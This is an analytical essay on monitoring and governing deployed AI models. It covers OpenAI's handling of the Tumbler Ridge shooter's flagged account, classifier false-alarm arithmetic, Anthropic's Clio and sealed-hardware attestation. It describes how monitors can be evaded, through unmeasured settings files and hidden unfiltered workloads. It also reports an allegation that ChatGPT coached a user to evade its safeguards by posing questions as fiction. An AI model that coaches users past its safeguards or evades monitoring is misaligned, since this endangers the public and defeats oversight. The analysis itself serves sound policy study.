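A penetration tester might have a genuine passport, a respected certificate and no criminal record. In March a bank hires her to look for faults in its payment system, and she uses the model to find one. In April a stranger offers her money to find a similar fault in another bank's system, without that bank's permission. She signs in with the same key and makes the same kind of request.

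Her credential was valid in both March and April, and it was useful to the AI company both times, because people who can pass the credential's checks are less likely than strangers to attack a bank. It could not help the company tell the two jobs apart, because d is 0 for that comparison. An anonymous version would have the same limitation.

OpenAI's policy forbids "dual-use" activities carried out "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". This covers the April job, but applying the rule requires facts that her credential doesn't contain. Anthropic prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent" in all three tiers, but she would break that rule only if she said what she was doing.

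A better credential would cover the job instead of the person. The bank could sign a digital permit that listed its own systems, the tester and the dates of the test. If the AI company controlled the tools that connected to the bank, it could block them from connecting to anything else. The tester in April would have no permit from the second bank, and the espionage group would have had none from its 30 targets. A zero-knowledge proof might show that a valid permit existed without revealing the bank's name, although the tools would still need a list of the systems they could connect to.

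Permits could therefore provide good evidence for a narrow but important kind of use. They work much less well when the model's answer is an explanation. A fault in a widely used program exists on every computer that runs it, so an explanation the tester gets under the first bank's permit would also help her attack the second bank. The permit would expire at the end of March, but she would still know how the fault worked.

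Other fields have no obvious equivalent of the bank's signature. A public health laboratory can prove that it is a laboratory, but there is no system owner who could sign a permit for what the laboratory will do with an explanation of how a virus spreads. The interior ministry from the earlier example would pass an identity check with an accurate credential, and it could still use the answers to pick out dissenters.

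OpenAI and Anthropic do not rely on credentials alone. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI would not store a customer's requests. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep data so that it can look for misuse after approval. By default, it also requires that people be able to review warnings from its automated systems. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support that review, so Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention.

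## How AI companies monitor chatbot users

Most people who use a chatbot never apply for special access or show identification. The company learns what they are doing mainly from what they type, so it has to examine conversations to catch misuse. OpenAI did this with the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its software flagged the account, its staff reviewed it, and in June 2025 the company closed it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

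### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT messages that raised concern at OpenAI described scenes of gun violence. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI's rule for police referrals at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company decided that the account did not meet it, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI also said that it tries not to over-enforce such rules because unannounced police visits can distress the account holder and referrals raise privacy concerns.

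OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as both confirmed in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). On 26 February, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" the previous June (O'Leary, 2026). She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the account to police, and that it would refer the same account today.

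She did not give a date for the change, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for one. If the looser rule was already in force before February, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had recently closed.

The people suing OpenAI describe the decision differently. They say two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). British Columbia's own lawsuit alleges that the company's leaders overruled its safety team. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

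After OpenAI closed her account, Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second one. OpenAI found it only after her name became public, although O'Leary says the company already had a system for spotting banned users who return. OpenAI's lawyers say that she averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If those figures are right, she must have sent most of her messages after June through the second account.

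American prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy and allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed the attack on Discord from November 2025 until the day it happened. According to these two accounts, her use of ChatGPT fell just as she began to discuss the attack on Discord. She may not yet have had a plan in June, so a perfect reading of her messages then might have found only a fascination with killing.

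The messages may still be worse than OpenAI's lawyers suggest. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom, and had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the Mother Jones article does not describe its sources. If the article is accurate, ChatGPT itself suggested a false purpose much like the one the spies gave Claude.

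### What Canada asked for

Federal ministers told OpenAI to change its procedures quickly or face legislation, The Logic reported. The company promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Solomon also wanted OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026). BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm that it would.

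In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose duties on social media and chatbot companies. According to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. It would also have to direct the user to a crisis service with a person available at that moment.

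The bill would require companies to publish their criteria, "if any", for reporting a risk of death or serious injury to the police, along with statistics on the reports they make. It does not set the criteria itself. The law professor Michael Geist had argued for a similar approach soon after the shooting, favoring openness over mandatory reporting (Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). Outsiders could use the statistics to see whether one company refers ten times as many users as another, but not to determine which company is judging them correctly.

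The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026). Of the changes made so far, OpenAI's change to its own rules would have affected Van Rootselaar's account most directly.

### From a flag to a police referral

Monitoring usually begins with a classifier, which can block an answer, warn the user or send the conversation to a human reviewer. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when a user seems to be planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team that can ban the account and refer imminent threats to the police. It said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. In her February 2026 letter, O'Leary said that mental health and behavioural experts now help the company assess difficult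 cases.

A company must keep conversations to do more than react to the latest message. A reviewer needs the earlier exchanges to judge whether a violent scene belongs to a novel, and someone must re-examine the evidence when a banned user appeals. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. If Anthropic flagged a conversation for breaking its usage policy, its 2025 rules let it keep the conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A conversation flagged by mistake can therefore stay on record longer than one that was never flagged.

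Banning is the quickest remedy and the easiest to evade. A banned user can open a second account, switch to a rival or download an open-weight model, and the only company that was watching them then loses track of them. Referral to the police avoids this, since officers can follow a person from one service to another, but a mistaken referral has much more serious consequences than a mistaken ban.

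### Rare threats among billions of messages

The company will be wrong very often because it handles so many messages and so few come from dangerous people. OpenAI said ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in the summer of 2025. The number is probably higher now, but the percentages below do not depend on it.

Suppose that one message in a million comes from somebody planning serious violence, and that a classifier flags 90% of those messages and 0.1% of the rest. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the classifier would catch 2,250 of the 2,500 dangerous messages and also flag about 2.5 million harmless ones. About one flag in 1,100, or 0.09%, would be correct.

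As with the toxic scoring rule in the drug-discovery example, a flag multiplies the odds of danger by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 900 here, compared with 30 in the earlier example, but the odds start at one in a million. If dangerous messages were 100 times as common, or false alarms 100 times as rare, about 8% of flags would be correct.

OpenAI could not realistically have people read everything the classifier flags. At one minute per flag, it would need about 5,200 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Some cases take much longer than a minute, and a dozen employees reportedly debated a single account in Tumbler Ridge.

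Catching more of the remaining 250 dangerous messages would also produce many false alarms. Suppose OpenAI lowers the classifier's threshold so that it detects 99% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The classifier would then catch 225 more dangerous messages a day and flag 22.5 million more harmless ones, which is 100,000 additional false alarms for each additional dangerous message caught.

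A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table assumes that the second check catches 90% of the dangerous messages that reach it.

| Checks | Flags left each day | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 2.5 million | 0.09% |
| A second check that clears 99.9% of the false alarms | 4,500 | 45% |
| A second check that clears 80% of the false alarms | 502,000 | 0.4% |

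The middle row assumes the two checks are independent, meaning that a message misjudged by the first is no more likely than others to be misjudged by the second. The bottom row is probably more realistic for a second classifier, because both classifiers would flag a convincing murder scene in a thriller. A human reviewer can do better by reading the rest of the conversation. But the second check also misses a tenth of the dangerous messages that the first one caught, so together they catch 81%.

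Counting repeated flags has the same strength and weakness. Suppose each user sends 30 messages a day, so 2.5 billion daily messages come from about 83 million people, and the company looks only at users with at least three flags in a day. If false alarms fall on messages at random, only about 330 harmless users will reach that threshold. Someone who discusses a planned attack in ten messages is almost certain to reach it.

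False alarms cluster on certain users, though. Suppose one user in 1,000 is writing a thriller, and the classifier flags a fifth of those users' messages. The overall false-alarm rate can still be 0.1%, but about 80,000 harmless users now reach three flags every day, most of them thriller writers. Counting more of their messages only makes them look more suspicious.

The figures rest on the assumption that a good enough reviewer could establish whether a user is "planning serious violence". In June 2025 OpenAI's classifier flagged an account that deserved attention, but people who had the messages in front of them then disagreed about whether to refer her to the police. Under the looser criteria they would have referred her, along with other users who write similar things and never hurt anybody. If 1,000 people a year wrote such messages and two of them went on to attack someone, a rule that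 referred them all would also send the police to 998 people who did not.

### Learning about use without identifying users

A company can also study use without looking for any particular person. Anthropic published a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. Clio produces a map of what people do with Claude, and works in several steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a large sample and notes features such as its topic and language. For the topic, it writes a short summary and has instructions to leave out names and other private details.
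2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar lists, and sorts them into groups.
3. Claude reads examples from each group and writes a title and description for it, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups that are too small. Anthropic sets a minimum for the number of separate accounts or conversations.
5. Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify somebody, and arranges the groups into broader categories that staff can browse.

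Counting accounts as well as conversations matters in the fourth step because one person might have 200 conversations about a rare illness, which would make a large group by conversations alone. If the minimum were 50 accounts, that group would not appear on the map, but neither would a group of 49 people asking how to poison a reservoir.

Anthropic first applied Clio to a million conversations and found that building websites and apps was the most common use. The company also used Clio to improve its classifiers. Some were wrongly flagging people who asked for help with their own CVs, and players of the game Dungeons & Dragons who discussed combat statistics.

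Clio's groups can also reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic found and removed a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. To do that, it had to trace a group back to the accounts in it. The same software can hide individual users or identify them, depending on who has access to the link between groups and accounts.

Later systems took both approaches. In 2025 Anthropic began using Clio for its Economic Index, which measures the kinds of work people do with Claude and reports only totals. Anthropic also described a method for monitoring models that operate a computer. One model summarises each session and another summarises the summaries, so that reviewers can find harmful patterns spread over many harmless-looking steps. Because this method is for finding misuse, it keeps the link to the account. For a study of how people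 use ChatGPT, OpenAI used automated classifiers to sort messages by topic so that the researchers did not have to read them.

Clio's privacy relies on Claude following its instructions and on the minimum group sizes. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a stricter system called Urania, which uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be almost as likely if any one conversation were missing. In its simplest form, adding or removing a conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>k</sup>, where a smaller k means stronger privacy.

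The same guarantee limits what anybody can learn about one dangerous user. Suppose an analyst looks at the published map and raises an alarm if it seems to include a particular threatening conversation. The alarm is one of the possible outcomes, so

**detection rate ≤ e<sup>k</sup> × false-alarm rate**

With k = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, no analysis of the map can detect the conversation more than 0.27% of the time. A company can get a useful answer about whether more people are asking about guns this year while maintaining strong privacy, but to find out whether one teenager in British Columbia is going to shoot somebody, it needs a different system that can lead to her account.

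### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

The best argument for that second kind of system is that OpenAI and the police each had information the other lacked. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there but returned them after the lawful owner petitioned. OpenAI had her messages about gun violence. A referral in June 2025 would have given the police both, and an officer who knew the family might have seen a danger that a reviewer in California could not.

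Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns against assuming that one report would certainly have prevented the attack. The attack came eight months after OpenAI closed the account, and the police already knew about the attacker's mental health. But a referral should not require certainty. Even a modest chance of preventing eight deaths would justify quite a few unnecessary police visits, if officers handled them well.

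Lawyers for the victims compare OpenAI to a therapist. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten, in a case where a patient had told his psychologist that he would kill a young woman and then killed her. OpenAI replied in November that this duty does not apply because neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot. The observation that no message mentioned the school also helps OpenAI, because California's rule for therapists concerns threats against victims who can reasonably be identified.

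The comparison is weak in one respect, because a therapist knows a few dozen patients, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. A duty to search all their conversations for threats would again produce many false alarms. But OpenAI's software had already found the account, and if the plaintiffs are right about the two reviewers, its staff had also judged the threat to be real, so the case does not depend on how hard OpenAI should have searched. A duty to act on such a finding would affect far fewer people than a duty to search every conversation.

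A company could avoid such a duty by having fewer people read fewer conversations. A penalty for missing a threat would encourage the opposite. Under Bill C-34, a company that breaks the rules could face a penalty of up to 10 million dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For offences such as defying an order from the regulator, fines could reach 20 million dollars or 5%. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has said that companies trying to avoid fines could suppress controversial but lawful speech, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. If missing a threat can lead to a fine but making a mistaken referral cannot, reviewers will refer too many people.

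Bruno rightly rejects a rule to report every disturbing conversation, because it would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He also rightly objects to a threshold that nobody outside the company can examine. An auditor could sample old cases, both those the company referred and those it did not, and compare the decisions with what later happened. That would be slow and imprecise, since most of the users will never attack anybody, but it would at least show whether reviewers apply the threshold consistently.

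People who expect someone to read their messages may also stop asking for help. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after the 2013 leak about NSA surveillance, though reading them is legal. The effect on chatbot use could be smaller, because users already know that a company stores what they type, or larger, because they tell a chatbot things they would never look up under their own name. The harm would be greatest among people with violent thoughts they do not want to act on, because they are the people a crisis line most needs to reach and they have the most to fear from a referral.

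### Stored conversations in court

A company does not fully control who reads the conversations it stores. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted evidence of how the chatbot used their articles. The order covered free and ordinary paid accounts, including chats that users had deleted themselves, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's business product.

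OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. Its duty to keep new conversations under the order ended on 26 September 2025, and the court formally lifted the order in October. The publishers could still seek evidence from the logs already saved. In a separate ruling in November, the same judge told OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that ruling in January 2026. Users did not have to be suspected of wrongdoing for their conversations to be included. Removing their names helps protect their privacy, but a person who tells a chatbot about her job, town and divorce may still be recognisable.

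The publishers' case, which had nothing to do with safety monitoring, shows a risk of storing conversations to catch dangerous users. Others can demand those records for unrelated reasons, and a company's privacy policy cannot override a court order. Deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping only flagged ones would reduce this risk. But under the assumptions used earlier, a single classifier would still add 2.5 million messages a day to the store, nearly all from harmless people.

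Governments want easier access too. A separate Canadian bill would make electronic service providers keep more metadata, such as records of who contacted whom and when, and would lower the threshold for police to obtain it, in some cases without a warrant. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) reports that the House of Commons has passed the bill and that the Senate proposed amendments on 25 November. More than 20 civil society groups oppose it, and one critic called the result a "filing cabinet" of data on millions of people not suspected of a crime.

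British Columbia and its privacy commissioner want OpenAI's records related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting for different purposes. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province calls the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review files the most important evidence in its lawsuit. The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could have influenced behaviour. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

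OpenAI has also asked the court in California to keep the full chat history sealed, saying that publication could harm the RCMP's investigation. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages containing over 29,000 messages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. The publisher of the Wall Street Journal has asked the court to unseal the records, and the judge will hear its request on 17 December.

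## Automatic filters inside sealed hardware

If software checked each conversation inside a sealed area of a chip and then erased it, the company would never store the conversations or be able to read them. A court could not order it to hand them over to publishers or prosecutors, and no employee would read a teenager's messages. This is the most serious reply to the claim that checking downstream use means watching users.

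*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) sets out this approach in detail. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI, but it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views. Gloria Z rejects the idea that people must give up privacy as a "freedom tax" in return for safety. The post suggests putting rules on use into the software that runs the model and having the hardware attest that the machine loaded this software. An auditor could then check how a company handles conversations without seeing any of them.

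### One request through a sealed system

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which cleaning products she should never mix. The protection starts before she types anything, when the server boots up. As each piece of software loads, the chip takes its fingerprint and adds it to a running record M. If H is the fingerprint function and c is the next piece of software, the chip calculates

**new M = H(old M, H(c))**

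The final M depends on every piece and on the order in which the pieces loaded. If an operator replaced the filter with a program that approved everything, M would be different, and the operator could not feasibly design a replacement that produced the correct M.

Her phone then requests an attestation from the server and includes a fresh random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old one. The chip signs M and the random number with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. If M does not match the published value for the approved software, the phone sends nothing.

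If it matches, the phone opens an encrypted session that ends inside the sealed area. The company's other computers pass the messages along but cannot decrypt them. A classifier in the sealed area reads the question and the model's answer and lets both through. The software could also check that she is an adult, using a zero-knowledge proof that does not reveal her name.

If the classifier had flagged her question, the software would have sent it to a second sealed system, where another program with its own published rules would decide what to do in place of a human reviewer. Finally, the software records how much computing the request used, and at regular intervals it adds a summary to a public log whose earlier entries nobody can change without detection. The summary might show that the filter checked two million requests and refused 300.

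An auditor can request the same attestation that her phone does and confirm that the filter was in place. Anthropic had no comparable check on its military customer, and Microsoft had none on Unit 8200. Attestation is far more practical than a zero-knowledge proof of each answer, which would slow the model down by several orders of magnitude, as Gloria Z notes.

### What Apple and WhatsApp still check

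Apple and Meta already run AI models in sealed hardware, but they built these systems for privacy and kept few checks on misuse.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. The servers delete each request after answering it, have no general-purpose logging, and give Apple's engineers no way to log in. Apple publishes a fingerprint of every version of the software, and iPhones send data only to servers running one of those versions. Each request carries a single-use credential that shows the request is valid without identifying the user.

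That credential can keep out unauthorised requests, but Apple describes no filter on what authorised users ask for. If somebody misused an answer, Apple could not look up who had requested it. The design would still allow a sealed server to screen prompts and answers automatically. According to WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design and safety for on-device foundation models*, the software that lets apps use Apple's on-device model does this.

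WhatsApp's system seems to retain more. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper updated in October 2026, describes servers that can summarise unread messages or suggest replies. Some of the models on these servers may classify what users send. The design hides the results from Meta. It also hides how much data flows to the classifiers, because a change in traffic could reveal that one of them had flagged something. The public log also has entries for an "integrity database" and for the thresholds of "integrity checks". Meta usually uses "integrity" for its work against abuse, so these are probably parts of a misuse filter.

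Such a filter could refuse a request, but it could not reveal to Meta who had made it. This limit matters more now than it did when the system only summarised messages, because WhatsApp users can privately ask an AI about almost anything through Incognito Chat, the subject of PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

Both systems also discard each request, so their operators cannot spot misuse that builds up over weeks, such as the activity Anthropic detected from the Chinese espionage group. A sealed system could keep an encrypted count of flags for each account and close the account when the count reached a limit. The company would then learn that somebody had broken a rule, but not what they had written.

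A sealed filter might have refused to describe violence to Jesse Van Rootselaar, but police could have visited her only if the software had released her identity and some of her messages to a person. Once a filter can release such information, users' privacy depends on the rule for when it does so.

### What an attestation proves

If the hardware is sound and auditors have studied the software, an attestation gives good evidence that a particular filter checked every request in a session. This evidence is valuable, but it covers only the computation, not what the user does with the answer.

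Moving a filter into sealed hardware also gives it no new information about purpose. The filter still could not tell the two military analysts apart, and the minimum help attackers receive does not change. Sealing does, however, protect the people whose conversations the filter reads.

Running filters inside sealed hardware may make some mistakes harder to correct. A classifier that wrongly flags millions of harmless messages no longer exposes them to strangers, but a novelist whose murder scene it blocks can contest the decision only by giving up her privacy and showing someone the scene.

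An attestation also cannot show that the approved software is trustworthy. A program that deletes every message and one that secretly copies every message can both produce a valid attestation. Someone has to read the source code, then confirm that the program on the server was built from it. Gloria Z points out that builds often vary slightly between machines, which makes the second check harder.

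### Chip makers, settings and hidden workloads

The scheme depends on a few chip manufacturers. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA create or certify the keys that sign attestations, so anyone who obtained the right key could sign a convincing report about software that never ran. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part to accept, especially for a treaty between states that do not trust each other's companies.

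Apple has reduced its dependence on any single manufacturer. In 2026 it began running some of its private AI on Google's servers, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation for the most sensitive components relies on at least two independent vendors. If each vendor had a 5% chance of a serious failure, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be only 0.25%. But the system uses technology from Intel, NVIDIA and Google, all American companies, so it protects users better against one careless vendor than against pressure from the US government.

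A second weakness is that an attestation covers only what the chip measured. Suppose the filter blocks any request with a risk score above 0.8, and the software reads that limit from a settings file after start-up. If the measurement leaves out the file, the operator can raise the limit to 1, so the filter blocks nothing, and the attestation will stay the same. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited WhatsApp's design, heavily emphasized gaps of this kind, and Gloria Z thinks they may be the most likely way for such a system to fail. They are also among the easier faults to fix, because engineers can add the missing settings to the measurement.

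The most difficult problem is a second workload on the same hardware. One computer can run several virtual machines, which are isolated from one another and behave like separate computers, but an attestation describes only one of them. An auditor could receive a perfect report from one virtual machine while another ran a model with no filter.

Gloria Z gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Take a site with 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs), each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and suppose the operator hides 1% of the computing:

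**10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.01 = 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second**

At that rate the hidden part would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds. That is about 116 days, which the post rounds to "about 100 days".

Surveillance would need much less computation. Suppose the interior ministry uses a model with 10 billion weights to check messages of 50 tokens each. The usual rule of thumb is two operations per weight for each token, so one message takes about 10<sup>12</sup> operations. Even at a tenth of their full speed, the hidden GPUs could check about 860 million messages a day, or 17 for every person in a country of 50 million.

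Auditors could look for the missing 1% with the power sensors, network taps and repeated samples described earlier. They could also demand, without warning, a calculation that a chip can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. These checks would catch many careless operators, but Gloria Z lists the problem among those with "no settled design".

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

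Even if engineers close most of these gaps, people could still object to the filter because of what it might be used to find later. Apple faced this objection in August 2021, when it announced a plan to detect images of child sexual abuse in photos that American users uploaded to iCloud.

Apple's plan could find only images that child-protection organisations had already identified. The organisations would give Apple a fingerprint of each image, and the phone would fingerprint each of the user's photographs and check for a match before uploading it. Unlike an ordinary commitment, Apple's method, NeuralHash, gives the same fingerprint to an image and a resized or slightly edited copy.

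The phone would not learn whether a photograph matched. It would attach an encrypted "voucher" to every upload, and Apple's servers could open the outer layer only if there was a match. Opening it would give them one share of the key needed to decrypt the rest. Apple set the threshold at about 30 matches and enforced it with algebra. Two points determine a straight line, and 30 points determine a polynomial curve of degree 29. The phone would choose such a curve whose value at zero was the key, and put one point on the curve in each voucher. Apple could calculate the key from 30 points, but with only 29, every possible key would remain equally likely. The key would open the matching vouchers, each of which contained a small copy of the photograph. An employee would look at the copies, and if they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report the user.

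The threshold made accidental accusations very unlikely. If errors were independent and one innocent photograph in a million matched by chance, somebody with 100,000 photographs would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match but almost no chance of 30. But within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and made unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that a second, secret check on its servers would catch such fakes.

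The more lasting objection was that the system would have worked equally well with fingerprints of protest posters on its list. The phone's owner could not have detected the change, because Apple encrypted the list. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan, warning that governments would demand additions. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, two Princeton researchers who had built a similar system, also concluded that such a system was dangerous because others could easily repurpose it.

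Apple had tried to prevent this. It said it would use a fingerprint only if child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it. It also said it would give every phone the same list and publish a fingerprint of the list so that outsiders could confirm that the lists matched. Apple promised to refuse government demands to search for other material, but critics doubted that a company could keep that promise in a country whose laws required it to comply.

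Apple postponed the plan that September and dropped it in December 2022. The following year its director of user privacy adopted the critics' argument, writing that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". Child-protection campaigners objected, with good reason, that known images of abuse would remain in people's accounts.

The system never launched, so nobody knows whether its list would have grown, but another list did grow. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. The shared database at first concentrated on groups under UN sanctions, such as Islamic State. In 2021 the organisation that runs it announced that it would add attackers' manifestos and other material, including some from far-right groups. When each addition is easy to defend, as these were, a list can grow a long way without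 anybody intending it.

### Who can change an AI filter

An AI filter is easier to redirect than Apple's list would have been. To search for something new, Apple would have needed fingerprints of particular images. A filter based on a language model classifies content by its meaning, so an operator could extend it to a new subject by adding a sentence to its instructions. The interior ministry's tool for finding dissenters is a filter of this kind, and a sealed safety filter could do the same job if somebody changed its instructions and let it send names to officials.

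One safeguard is to publish the filter. Meta is doing this with Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature that warns users about suspicious messages from people outside their contacts. The model runs on the user's phone, and Meta publishes its weights so that researchers can check that it looks only for scams. Even if they test it on thousands of political messages, they cannot easily rule out a hidden reaction to a phrase that nobody thought to try.

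Publishing a filter is also riskier when it guards a powerful model. Attackers could practise on their own copy until their prompts passed, and a filter for biological weapons might reveal which details are most dangerous. For Private Processing, Meta gives researchers the program code but keeps the models and their instructions private.

As another safeguard, every version of the Scam Alert model must appear in a public log before any phone will use it, so Meta could not secretly send a special version to one dissident. If a company logs only the fingerprint of a private model, though, outsiders can see when the model changed but not whether it now flags bomb-making or criticism of the president.

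The third possibility is to require several key-holders to approve each change. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs each version of Scam Alert with a key that Meta does not have. Its signature confirms that the version is the one in the log, but does not mean that Cloudflare approves of what the model flags. A stronger system would give keys to organisations that examine each change and can refuse it.

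Suppose there are three such organisations, each with a 20% chance of giving in to improper government pressure and a 10% chance of being slow to approve an urgent, legitimate change.

| Signatures needed | Improper change succeeds | Urgent change is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation, acting alone | 20% | 10% |
| Two of three | 10% | 3% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27% |

These figures apply only if the organisations act independently, in which case requiring two of three signatures looks like a sensible compromise. If all three are in the same country and its parliament passes a law requiring the change, they will probably all sign.

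Together, published weights, a log and independent key-holders would make secret changes much harder. They would not stop a government from openly and lawfully extending the list, which was a large part of the objection to Apple's plan. Scam Alert limits that danger by giving the filter no means of reporting anyone. It shows the user a warning, and Meta receives nothing about a particular conversation unless the user chooses to send it. If a government forced new subjects onto the list, users would see unwanted warnings, but no official would receive their names. Such a filter also cannot alert the police to a planned attack.

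### Ansari's survey of twenty mechanisms

Sealed hardware is one of many ways to govern a model while people are using it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty of them, including usage meters, identity checks, content filters and off-switches. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in its products.

The survey also considers who might try to defeat each mechanism. It defines twelve possible adversaries by combining four roles (the developer, the company or government that deploys the model, the user, and someone who modifies it) with three levels of ability. The table shows the results for four mechanisms. "Not applicable" means the mechanism is not relevant to that adversary.

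| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of answers | In use | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Account identity and request tracing | In use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Attestation from a TEE | Two to three years | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each answer | Five to ten years | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

None of the twenty is rated adequate against a deployer as capable as a powerful state. The high readiness ratings apply when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium ability, which describes most chatbot companies and most of their customers. Modifying a model can also remove the safeguards trained into it, although controls in the surrounding service may remain.

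These are one researcher's judgements. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. Ansari collected the evidence in May 2026 from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, none of which then offered sealed inference as part of its standard model service. The sample excludes Apple's and Meta's systems, so the technology is probably closer to general use than the table suggests. That would not improve its rating against a state, because Apple and Meta designed their systems to reassure customers, and neither has much commercial reason to protect customers from a government that owns the machines.

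### Attestation of a government's machines

Gloria Z suggests applying the same method to governments. An outside auditor could request attestations from a government's servers and verify that officials are not misusing AI for surveillance. The idea is attractive because it would let citizens' representatives check the government without giving anyone a new store of private data.

An auditor could verify a narrow promise. Suppose a benefits office says its chatbot answers questions about payments and cannot search people's messages. The auditor could read the software, request attestations and confirm that this is true of the chatbot. The promise would also be easier to enforce from inside, because an employee who saw the office using some other program would know that it had broken a public commitment.

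The broader claim that a government is not using AI for surveillance also covers machines the government has not declared, so verifying it requires meeting Scher and Thiergart's condition that the verifier know about every running copy. A government is also unusually well placed to evade the check, since it has physical access to its own chips, can put legal pressure on manufacturers, and can classify a building to keep auditors out.

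The interior ministry could therefore pass the audit and still use the model to list dissenters. Every server in its declared data centre could attest to running a public filter that blocks requests to rank citizens by their politics, and the filter could work perfectly. The ministry would compile the list on a hundred GPUs in another building, which run the same weights without the filter.
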